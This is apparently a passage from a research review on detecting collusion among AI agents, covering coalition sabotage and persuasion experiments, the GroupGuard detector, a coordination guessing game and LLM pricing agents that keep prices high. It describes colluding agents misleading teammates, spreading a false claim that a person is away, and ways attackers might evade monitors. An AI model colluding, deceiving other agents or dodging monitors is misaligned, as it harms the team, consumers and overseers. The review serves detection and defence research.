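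Coalitions made up only of departments had less control. When they tried the same thing, the team's regret again stayed near normal, but their own regret rose to between 0.2 and 0.32. Supply agents also made sabotage more effective. When a coalition that included one tried to damage the team even at its own expense, the team's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3.

Coalition advantage can reveal a coalition that leaves the total unchanged, but only if the auditor knows which agents to include. Nakamura and colleagues assume that membership is known. A team of six has 15 possible pairs, and an auditor who calculates the advantage of each will probably find one that looks suspicious by chance. The graph helps here, as the weak claim predicts, because a private channel between two agents narrows the 15 pairs to one.

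A dependency graph can also show which agents could do unusual damage, such as the one that controls the hospital's supplies. An auditor can watch these agents closely before there is any sign of collusion.

### What changes with the shape of the network

The network affects how easily agents can mislead one another. Nakamura and colleagues had colluding agents try three persuasion tactics on the ticket task. With "helpful misdirection", the colluders presented poor choices as good for the other agent. With an "authority nudge", they claimed to be in charge. With a "reciprocity trade", they presented a self-serving action as a favour and asked for something in return.

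The researchers ran each tactic with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Kimi K2 on three networks. In a star, all messages go through one agent. In a complete network, any agent can talk to any other, and in a random network chance decides which pairs can talk. Averaged over the three models, the coalition's regret was as follows (lower is better for the colluders):

| Network | No persuasion | Helpful misdirection | Authority nudge | Reciprocity trade |
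|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 7.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Complete | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Random | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

The paper concludes that persuasion generally helps the colluders, but these numbers support that only for the star network. Persuasion reduced the coalition's regret in 13 of the 27 combinations of model, network and tactic. At least one of the three tactics did so in eight of the nine pairings of model and network, but even if the tactics did nothing, the best of three would beat the baseline about three-quarters of the time. Each result also rests on only five versions of the task.

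Persuasion sometimes backfired badly. Claiming authority raised GPT-4o-mini's coalition regret from 3.6 to 9.4 on the random network. According to Nakamura and colleagues, colluders who used the bolder tactics tended to choose the same attractive ticket and lose points for the duplicate.

In a separate test on the meeting task, colluding agents repeatedly claimed that one person was away all week. In most kinds of network, the more agents repeated the claim, the more widely the others believed it. The team's score often changed less than its beliefs did, so a monitor that checks only outcomes could miss a successful lie.

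When each colluder lied about a different person, fewer agents believed the claims, but the team's score fell more. Belief often stayed low in star and complete networks, where no two agents are more than two steps apart and agents can more easily check a claim with others. An auditor could use the graph to find agents that have no second source for a claim, but would still have to compare the claim with the facts to know whether anyone is lying to them.

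As a remedy, Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a tamper-proof record of the person's true availability, which reduced the number of agents that believed the lie from 8 of 40 to none. The colluders sent about as many false messages as before, so the communication graph would have barely changed.

They also tested a monitor that read the private channel and posted any coordination it flagged on the public board. In 40 paired runs of the ticket task with instructions to collude, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. But they instructed the monitor to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not it harmed anyone, so it would also flag Ann's and Bob's agents for honestly agreeing on their hours. The experiment had no honest pairs, so it can't show how often this would happen. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes groups that coordinate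 honestly in a private channel among its controls.

### GroupGuard and the meaning of an arrow

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for graph-based detection. By default, five agents discuss a maths, general-knowledge or coding question for up to three rounds, and two of them try to lead the team to a wrong answer. The attackers may endorse each other to create a false consensus, gang up on one member, or reject every suggestion from agents outside their group.

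GroupGuard builds its graph from the public discussion. An auditing agent reads each message and labels it as support, a challenge or neutral information. The software then looks for groups whose members support one another and challenge outsiders. For a false consensus, it calculates

suspicion = *α* × loyalty + (1 − *α*) × aggression.

Loyalty is the average strength of support between members, aggression is the average strength of their challenges to outsiders, and *α* is normally 0.5. If two agents in a team of five support each other with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, their loyalty is 0.8. Each can challenge three outsiders, so there are six possible arrows. If the strengths of these challenges total 1.8, aggression is 0.3 and the suspicion score is 0.55.

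Agents with high scores then take a "honeypot" test, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to expose bad intentions. One question describes a colleague who finds a mistake in the agent's code, with answers ranging from fixing the mistake to recruiting allies to defend it. If an agent fails, GroupGuard cuts its outgoing links so it can no longer influence the others.

GroupGuard's detection accuracy averaged 79.8% across three attacks, three models and five sets of questions. AutoDefense, which analyses the text of agents' responses, averaged 68.2%. G-SafeGuard, the message-graph detector that did poorly against AScope's attacks, averaged 78.9%. It probably did better here because these attacks take place entirely in messages. The small difference between GroupGuard and G-SafeGuard is not strong evidence that either is better, but GroupGuard is more practical in one respect because it doesn't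 need labelled training data.

Tao and colleagues also tested the graph stage without the honeypot, and accuracy against a false consensus fell from 83.2% to 63.4%. If half the cases were guilty, the gap between recall and false-alarm rate was 0.27, compared with 0.66 for the full system. If accuracy was instead measured over individual agents, two in five of whom were attackers, a detector that flagged nobody would have scored 60%.

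The graph stage may still have been a useful filter. The honeypot tests only agents that the graph stage has flagged, so it can clear suspects but can't find new ones. The full system caught about 89% of false-consensus attackers on average. If that figure and the graph stage's 63.4% accuracy describe the same runs, the graph stage must have flagged at least that share of attackers, along with more than half of the innocent cases. Acting on the graph alone would then have isolated many honest agents.

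Even this stage had more information than a communication graph contains. Without the labels for support and challenge, GroupGuard can't calculate loyalty or aggression. If five agents each address the whole group once per round, the unlabelled graph is the same whether two of them are colluding or everyone is honest. The test therefore doesn't measure accuracy on a graph without message content, where accuracy would probably be close to chance.

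The labels don't show which agents are honest either. Two honest agents with the right answer may support each other and challenge three agents who are wrong, which would give them the same suspicion score as a pair of attackers. With the honeypot included, 71% to 90% of GroupGuard's flags were correct, depending on the attack and the type of question.

The attackers in these tests were also unusually easy to recognise from the labelled graph. To create a false consensus, they were instructed to endorse each other immediately and explicitly, which is what the loyalty score measures. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might imitate honest discussion to avoid detection. A pair that disagreed about minor points and supported outsiders on others could lower its score while pushing the team toward the same wrong answer.

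## A guessing game played without messages

GroupGuard could calculate its suspicion scores only because the agents wrote messages that another model could label. Agents can also coordinate without writing to one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with a number game that *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) had introduced for people. A computer picks a hidden target, and in each round every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50. The group wins when the guesses add up to the target. Agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing. After each round, they all get the same feedback, either "too high" or "too low".

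### Why ten identical players get stuck

In an example from Riedl's project page, ten agents have to reach 55. Suppose they all use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback has left open, and all round down:

| Round | Each agent's guess | Sum | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | too high |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | too low |
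| 5 | 4 | 40 | too low |
| 6 | 5 | 50 | too low |

Ten identical whole-number guesses add up to a multiple of ten, so they can't make 55. If the agents keep following the feedback, they all go up to 6, are told "too high", go back to 5, are told "too low", and repeat this forever. But if five agents move up to 6 in round 7 and the other five stay at 5, the sum is 30 + 25 = 55 and the group wins.

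The agents can reach this split without planning it. If each of them tossed a fair coin between 5 and 6, exactly five would choose 6 about 25% of the time, so the group would probably win within a few rounds. In 7,150 preliminary games, Riedl found that raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. Each extra group member reduced the odds by about 8%.

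Roberts and Goldstone also showed that players need to know little about one another. They simulated players who started with different step sizes and took smaller steps whenever the feedback changed direction, without considering what anyone else might do. Groups of these players needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for groups of people. Winning the game is therefore weak evidence that a group has divided the work on purpose.

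### One graph for three conditions

Riedl's main experiment had 200 groups in each of three conditions. Every group had ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1.

- *Plain*: each agent saw the rules, its own earlier guesses and the feedback, and had instructions to start with binary search.
- *Personas*: each agent also had a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- *Personas and others*: the agents also had instructions to think about what the others might guess and, as a secondary approach, to adapt their own guesses to complement the group.

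The communication graph for this game has ten points and no arrows. A fuller dependency graph adds the program that scores the guesses, with an arrow from each agent to the scorer and another back. Neither graph changes across the three conditions. A provenance graph that included the prompts would show that the instructions differed, but not what the agents did with them.

The arrows through the scorer show that each agent's guess affects the feedback, which affects everyone's next guess. So an auditor also can't rule out coordination by arguing that the agents are independent.

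As in the simulated influence campaign, part of the coordination was not emergent in the strict sense. In the last condition, agents received an instruction to complement one another, but it didn't specify which of them should guess high and which low. No group received this instruction without personas, so the experiment can't show whether it would work alone.

### Information that agents carry only together

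A version of the game with two agents shows what kind of pattern Riedl was looking for. Suppose the target is 11 and each agent is equally likely to guess 5 or 6, independently of the other:

| First agent | Second agent | Sum | Win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | no |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | yes |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | yes |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | no |

The group wins only if the guesses differ, a rule called exclusive-or. Someone who knows both guesses can predict the result with certainty, but knowing only the first agent's guess gives no better than a 50% chance of predicting it.

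Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ p(*x*, *y*) × log<sub>2</sub> [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) × p(*y*)) ]

Each of the four combinations of one agent's guess and the result has a probability of ¼. Independence would also give ½ × ½ = ¼, so every logarithm is 0 and the guess carries 0 bits of information about the result. When both guesses are considered, each row of the table has a probability of ¼, while independence between the pair of guesses and the result would give ¼ × ½ = ⅛. Every logarithm is therefore 1, and the two guesses together carry 1 bit.

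This joint information is synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, separate it from other kinds by splitting what two sources *A* and *B* tell us about an outcome *Y* into four parts:

I(*A*, *B*; *Y*) = redundancy + unique(*A*) + unique(*B*) + synergy

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources provide about an outcome into four parts. Redundancy is information that either source provides by itself, unique information (one part for each source) comes from only that source, and synergy is available only from both together. In the two-agent game, synergy is 1 bit and the other three parts are 0. If the two agents always made the same guess, anything that one guess revealed about an outcome would be redundant.

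An investigator who infers a graph by comparing agents two at a time can miss synergy completely. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, demonstrate this for transfer entropy, a popular measure for drawing arrows between series of observations. It measures how much the past of one series improves predictions of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides:

T(*X* → *Z*) = I(*Z* now; past of *X* | past of *Z*)

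The vertical bar means "given". In their example, *X* and *Y* are fresh coin tosses at every step, and *Z* is the exclusive-or of the previous tosses of *X* and *Y*. The transfer entropy from *X* to *Z* and from *Y* to *Z* is 0 bits in each case. A graph drawn from these numbers has three unconnected points, although *X* and *Y* together determine *Z*.

Accounting for the third series helps only partly. Given the past of *Y*, the past of *X* provides 1 bit about *Z*, and the same is true with *X* and *Y* exchanged. The graph then has two arrows worth 1 bit each, but *Z* contains only 1 bit in total. James and colleagues suggest starting with a hypergraph, in which one link can join three or more points.

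The co-action graphs that investigators use on social media would miss such a group for the same reason, since they compare pairs of accounts. A provenance graph built from logs does better because, if a program reads *X* and *Y* to produce *Z*, the log records both dependencies, though not the rule that combines the two inputs.

### Measuring coordination from the guesses

Riedl's method needs a record of each agent's guesses and the target, but no messages or model internals. It first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. If ten agents' guesses have to add up to 55, the equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 5 becomes −0.5. The method then sorts the results into two bins, high and low.

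The first test measures synergy in pairs of agents. The two sources are the agents' current positions, and the outcome is the pair's positions in the next round. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median over all of them.

The second test uses a macro criterion, so called because it concerns the group as a whole. The group's error *V* is the sum of its guesses minus the target. The test compares how well the current error predicts the next one with how well the individual agents' positions *X*<sub>k</sub> predict it:

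S = I(*V*<sub>t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> I(*X*<sub>k,t</sub>; *V*<sub>t+1</sub>)

When ten identical agents alternate between 5 and 6, the current error perfectly predicts the next one, providing 1 bit of information about it. Each agent's guess provides the same bit, so the formula subtracts it ten times, giving S = 1 − 10 = −9. Because of this repeated subtraction, a negative score does not rule out synergy.

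A positive score doesn't show that agents have taken complementary roles either. Suppose ten agents only follow the feedback. Each guesses slightly above its equal share after "too low" and slightly below it after "too high", with normally distributed random variation five times as large as this shift. The current error then provides about 0.168 bits of information about the next error, while each agent's position provides only 0.0094. The score is 0.168 − 10 × 0.0094 = 0.074, which is positive because much of the random variation cancels out in the sum, making the sum a better guide than any one agent. Riedl and Rosas (2026) also warn, in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, that a positive score reflects the group signal rather than synergy if the individual terms are close to zero.

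To judge whether a score is unusually high, Riedl recalculates it on shuffled data, normally 200 times. There are two ways of shuffling, shown here for two agents over four rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *As played*: agent A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| *As played*: agent B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| *Identities shuffled*: agent A | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| *Identities shuffled*: agent B | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
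| *Time shuffled*: agent A | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| *Time shuffled*: agent B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Shuffling identities reassigns the guesses among the agents within each round. The group's sums stay the same, but agent A no longer always guesses high. If the real score is well above the shuffled ones, it depended on which agent made which guess. Shuffling time moves blocks of two rounds but keeps all the guesses in each round together. This tests whether the order of the rounds mattered.

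A third test looks for lasting differences between agents, which is the closest the method comes to measuring division of labour. Riedl fits three statistical models to the guesses, after subtracting the equal share:

1. guess = average + effect of the round + noise
2. the same, plus a constant for each agent
3. the same, plus a trend over time for each agent

If the second model fits significantly better than the first, some agents tend to guess higher than others throughout the game. If the third fits better still, the agents also change their guesses at different speeds.

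Roberts and Goldstone had measured roles in human groups more simply, by how strongly each player reacted to the feedback. In groups of ten or more, players became more consistent over the rounds, and groups whose members differed more from one another reached the target sooner. Such differences didn't predict speed in groups of two or three. *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2023) suggests that roles emerge when people choose actions that complement what they expect others to do. That may be true of people, but the simulated players did just as well without such expectations.

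### What the instructions changed

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The measures of coordination did:

| Measure (GPT-4.1) | Plain | Personas | Personas and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that pass the pairwise synergy test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Macro criterion above its shuffled value | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
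| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest groups | More groups | Most groups |

Riedl concludes that thinking about the others turns a loose collection of agents into a stable group with a common goal. The last two rows support this best. In the final condition, agents differed more consistently from one another, and the positions of any three of them gave more information about where the group was heading.

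The evidence for more synergy in the final condition is much weaker. According to Riedl's project page, both synergy measures are significantly elevated in that condition. They are above their shuffled values in at least some analyses, but not higher than in the other conditions. Only half as many groups pass the pairwise test in the final condition as in the plain one, and the macro criterion also has its weakest result in the final condition.

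Riedl also tested whether three agents predict the next error better than the best two of them. In the final condition, the third agent added essentially nothing, which points to alignment between pairs of agents rather than a pattern found only in larger groups. Riedl's explanation is that the agents can respond only to the group's feedback, so they cannot form particular ties with one another.

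An auditor examining a single team would have a more basic problem, because the macro criterion can detect a tendency across many groups but gives very little evidence about whether a particular group is coordinating. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed it at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would normally produce. The combined evidence from 600 groups was still highly significant, as can happen when many groups score slightly above their shuffled data.

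The link with performance is also uncertain. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs a shared aim as well as different contributions. Riedl separately estimated how much the final condition improved success by increasing synergy, and the confidence interval just included zero (p = 0.053). Both analyses cover only the first ten rounds, and 23% of the games had ended before then, so Riedl reweighted the remaining games.

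Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition:

| Model | Success rate across the three conditions | Groups with lasting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Under 15% | 80–92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53–61% | 68–86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60–75% | 64–86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51–71% | 89–97% |

The smallest model provides the clearest evidence that lasting differences between agents are not enough to show a useful division of labour. Most of its groups had such differences, yet they usually alternated between too high and too low until the game ended. Such differences are also common in the plain condition, where every agent has the same instructions. One possible reason is that each agent sees its own earlier guesses, so a difference that arises by chance in the first rounds may persist.

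Qwen3 had a different problem. When an agent heard that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it often reasoned in circles, because it did not realise that the other agents' guesses had changed too, or could not work out how. To prevent this, Riedl told the Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once. This instruction may have made their guesses more persistent and increased the measured differences between agents.

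### Where the measurements are fragile

The games are short for this kind of analysis. With two bins, a pair of agents has four possible positions in one round and four in the next, which makes 16 combinations. A ten-round game provides only nine transitions between rounds for estimating how common each combination is. Small samples tend to inflate information measures, and the shuffling and other corrections can remove only part of the error. When Riedl limited the macro test to the first ten rounds, only the final condition remained significant (p = 0.028).

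Two bins also discard a lot of detail, since a guess just above an agent's median counts the same as one far above it. Using three bins raises the number of combinations to 81. With three bins, the results of the pairwise test depended on how Riedl removed patterns that agents could produce independently:

| What was subtracted first | Plain | Personas | Personas and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's linear trend | p = 0.0004 | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.99 |
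| The guesses of a simple binary searcher | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

There is synergy in every condition except the last with the first correction, but only in the last with the second. Riedl reasonably prefers the second because it removes more of what agents do by following the feedback alone. Still, because the conclusion reverses with the choice of correction, it is not yet a reliable basis for judging a real team.

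The choice of redundancy measure is a deeper problem, particularly for the pairwise test. Suppose two agents act independently, each agent's current position determines its own next position, and all four combinations of high and low are equally common. Each agent's current position then carries 1 bit about the pair's next positions. Since these bits concern different agents, the natural description is 1 unique bit from each and no synergy.

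The measure that Williams and Beer proposed, which Riedl uses, gives a different answer. For each possible outcome, it takes the smaller of the two amounts of information, without checking whether the sources provide the same information. Here it reports 1 bit of redundancy. Rearranging the decomposition gives

synergy = I(*A*, *B*; *Y*) − I(*A*; *Y*) − I(*B*; *Y*) + redundancy

which is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit of synergy between two agents that have nothing to do with each other. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) discusses this "two-bit copy problem", and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) had already proposed another measure.

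As a check, Riedl repeated the analysis with a second measure, which takes the smaller of the two sources' total information. It gives the same wrong answer in this example. The paper calls this measure conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but under the equation, overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy. Riedl and Rosas now recommend checking results with a measure from a different family, which could give a different result.

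Shuffling could cancel the false synergy if it moved each agent's guesses separately, because the shuffled data would preserve each agent's habits. The main text of Riedl's paper describes a time shuffle of roughly this kind. The appendix describes the shuffle in the table above, which moves all the agents together and breaks about half of the links between one round and the next. Breaking these links would also weaken each agent's habits in the shuffled data, so some of the false synergy could remain in the corrected score.

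An auditor must also choose the group signal. The error is a natural choice here because we know the agents are trying to reach the target. Riedl also tried the weighted combination of guesses that varied most, which doesn't require knowing the target. Neither signal necessarily matches what a colluding group wants. The pairwise test avoids this choice, but it can't detect synergy that appears only among three or more agents.

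Finally, Riedl tested a single task, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour. Each action is a number, so agents are easy to compare and their guesses are easy to divide into bins. For the briefing team, somebody would first have to turn drafts and corrections into a few categories, and the result could depend heavily on how they did it. The method would be easier to apply to sellers that affect one another only through market prices.

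Another experiment could separate mutual adaptation from the effects of shared feedback. A researcher could record the feedback from one game and replay it to ten new agents, regardless of their guesses. These agents would have the same instructions but could not affect one another. If their guesses had as much synergy and as many lasting differences as those in the original game, the feedback, the instructions and the agents' own habits would be enough to explain the pattern.

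## Pricing agents that see only the market

Sellers in a market are in much the same position as the agents in Riedl's guessing game. Sellers can coordinate without communicating because each can watch the prices and respond. Economists have long argued that this can be enough to keep prices high. Since 2020, experiments have shown that pricing software can also keep prices high without being instructed to.

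### How sellers keep prices high without talking

Suppose two shops sell similar heaters and set their prices every week. If both price high, each earns 10 that week. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. If both price low, each earns 6. In any single week, a shop earns more with the low price, whatever the other does.

But the shops will meet again next week. Each could price high for as long as the other does, and switch to the low price for good after the first undercut. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a profit of 1 next week. Pricing high forever is worth

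10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting once, followed by low prices forever, is worth

15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ, or δ ≥ 5/9 (about 0.56). Two shops at least this patient have no reason to undercut each other.

A temporary punishment can deter undercutting. An agent that undercuts gains 5 in the first week and loses 4 in each week of low prices that follows. One week of low prices is never enough to deter it, but two are enough if δ is at least about 0.72.

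Economists call this tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) says that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, so the two shops may not be breaking any rule. If they aren't, their coordination is collusion only in the economists' sense.

When colluding shops see only public prices, their dependency graph has an arrow from each shop to the price list and another back. Honest competitors have the same arrows, since they also post prices and look at their rivals'. The total variation distance between the two distributions of graphs is therefore 0, and no detector that uses only the graph can beat chance. Adding times to the graph would not help much, because honest competitors also tend to cut their prices after a rival does, to avoid losing customers.

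### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable it expects each action to be in each situation. Here the action was a price and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices for each of two sellers, there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each round, the program updated one of them:

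new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. A program usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tried one at random, less often over time. The programs had no prior information about the market and no way to communicate.

The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the available extra profit the programs captured:

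profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the heater example, shops that earned 9 a week on average would have a profit gain of (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 75%. The programs' profit gains ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of settings. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

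However, the programs learned very slowly. A pair typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their strategies settled, which would be impractical for most real businesses.

### Were the programs just bad at learning?

High prices could also mean that the programs never learned that undercutting is profitable. Suppose a program tries a low price early, when its rival is also trying one. It earns little, lowers its estimate of what that price will earn, and rarely tries it again. If both programs make this mistake, prices stay high even though neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

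Several economists have made objections of this kind. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the dispute. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that too little experimentation can produce results that look like collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza traced similar results to the structure of the learning rule. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

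Calvano and colleagues took the problem seriously because of a suspicious result in an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak. The programs in that study held back output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past actions and so could not punish anyone. The programs without memory held back more than those with it.

Calvano and colleagues' own programs behaved more as the theory predicts. When δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from about 85% to 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 points of that 16%. The gain rose slightly again at even lower values of δ, probably because δ also affects how the program learns. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. In the main setting, both programs played a best response to each other in about half the sessions and usually came close in the rest.

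### Changing one price

The most direct reply was an experiment on the finished programs. Once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs follow their learned strategies again. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Price before the cut | Rival's response to a small cut | Does the cut pay? |
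|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Low | Small adjustment | No, the old price was already the best one |
| Poor learning | High | Weak or erratic | Usually |
| Tacit collusion | High | Deep cut, then a gradual return | No |

The programs' behavior matched the last row. Whether the forced cut was large or small, the rival lowered its price by about 13% in the next round, from the settled price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time, and cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

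The response to small cuts is especially good evidence. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, for example, both programs priced well below 1.74 in the next round. A system that drifted back to its resting point would have raised its price. Random mistakes in an unfamiliar situation can't easily explain the pattern either. The 15 prices average about 1.70, so a program that picked one at random would cut by about 4% on average, far less than 13%.

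The test does not show how the programs acquired these strategies, and the critics may still be right about other algorithms. But it can distinguish two explanations that a dependency graph can't. The graph contains an arrow from one seller's price to the other seller, and the test measures how the second seller responds to that price.

The test also doesn't require access to model internals. Calvano and colleagues had complete access, since a program's strategy is a list of 225 prices, one for each situation. They still found the strategies hard to summarise because the details varied so much between sessions, and used the forced cut to find out what the strategies did.

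They also drew one pair of strategies as a graph. Each point was a pair of prices, and its arrow led to the pair the two programs would choose next. Following the arrows from any point eventually led back to the same pair of high prices, usually by way of lower ones. Although this is not a dependency graph, it does reveal the punishment. However, drawing it requires knowing what both sellers would do in all 225 situations, and logs of a settled market would contain only one or two of them.

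Outside a simulation, a regulator can't normally set a shop's price. It could look for occasions when one seller changed its price for reasons of its own, such as a clearance sale, and study how rivals responded. A rise in wholesale costs would not work as well because it is a common cause that affects every seller. The timing of sellers' adoption of pricing software can provide weaker evidence. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

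### Two routes to high trading profits

Both explanations can be correct, even for the same kind of algorithm. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which several programs have private information about an asset's value. The more aggressively they trade on this information, the more of it the price reveals, so as a group they earn more by trading cautiously. The programs, which also used Q-learning, sustained higher profits than they would have earned under competition.

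Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In the first, a price-trigger strategy, the programs respond to a suspicious price movement by punishing whoever may have traded too aggressively. The second, which Fair Observer calls "homogenized learning biases", involves no punishment.

Such a bias can arise from bad luck that a program never corrects. Suppose a cautious trade reliably earns 8, while an aggressive trade earns 12 on average but with large swings. A program whose first aggressive trades go badly may rate them below 8 and nearly stop making them, so its estimate stays too low. A program that overrates aggressive trades keeps making them and soon learns their true value. The errors that persist therefore favour caution. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade cautiously and profits stay high.

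The shared learning rule is a common cause in the second case. But an auditor who added it to the graph still couldn't tell which mechanism was at work, because programs that punish one another may also share a learning rule. Forcing one program to trade aggressively should help distinguish the two, since the others would retaliate only under the first mechanism.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion when, by the Wharton paper's own account, there is no agreement, communication or intent. This is partly a dispute about words, since Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments, a definition the first mechanism fits. Brown's objection is stronger against the second mechanism, where each program makes a mistake that happens to benefit the others.

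### Language models and the fear of a price war

Language models remove the practical obstacle of slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and wrote down plans and insights for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor or avoiding price wars. The agents could communicate only through prices.

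The experiment used two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts but clearly higher with the first, sometimes exceeding even the monopoly price. Two merchants could therefore get different results from wording that neither would think of as a pricing strategy.

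The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices higher partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from the prompt that led to higher prices.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such plans mattered by resetting the runs to an early round, erasing an agent's notes, and inserting a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a gap of about 0.92 between cost and the monopoly price. Inserting a plan to undercut instead lowered the price by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both results. This is good evidence that the plans affect prices. But explicit mentions of price wars are rare, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the high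 price they account for.

There is less evidence that the agents punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the first prompt, the coefficient on the competitor's price was 0.103, so a 10-cent cut by the competitor predicts a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next round. With the second prompt, the coefficient was only 0.022. Fish and colleagues describe these results as consistent with rewards and punishments.

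The measured response to a rival's price cut is also consistent with ordinary competition. Under the demand formula, a seller that cared only about its next round's profit and expected its rival's price to stay the same would respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents. The measured response is much smaller, and would build up to only about 2 cents even if the rival's cut lasted. A stronger test would reset a settled run, force one agent to cut its price, and compare what follows with reruns without the forced cut.

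Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents less patient by telling them that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, a low enough δ makes tacit collusion impossible, but average prices hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 for the same prompt without this instruction). Fish and colleagues didn't tell the agents how strong the preference should be, so the agents could still have been patient enough to collude. The agents also mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

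In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, a newer model with much better reasoning. The average price was still well above the competitive level, at 1.79, which is about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit gain was 43%.

### Four current models in one market

Lee's experiment is broader, with four sellers instead of two and inexpensive models from four companies. There were 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of models. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Some of the results were as follows:

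| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

A low profit gain can come from overpricing as well as from competition. The GPT-5 nano sellers mostly drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying, which was bad for everyone. An auditor who checked only profits would have missed the overpricing.

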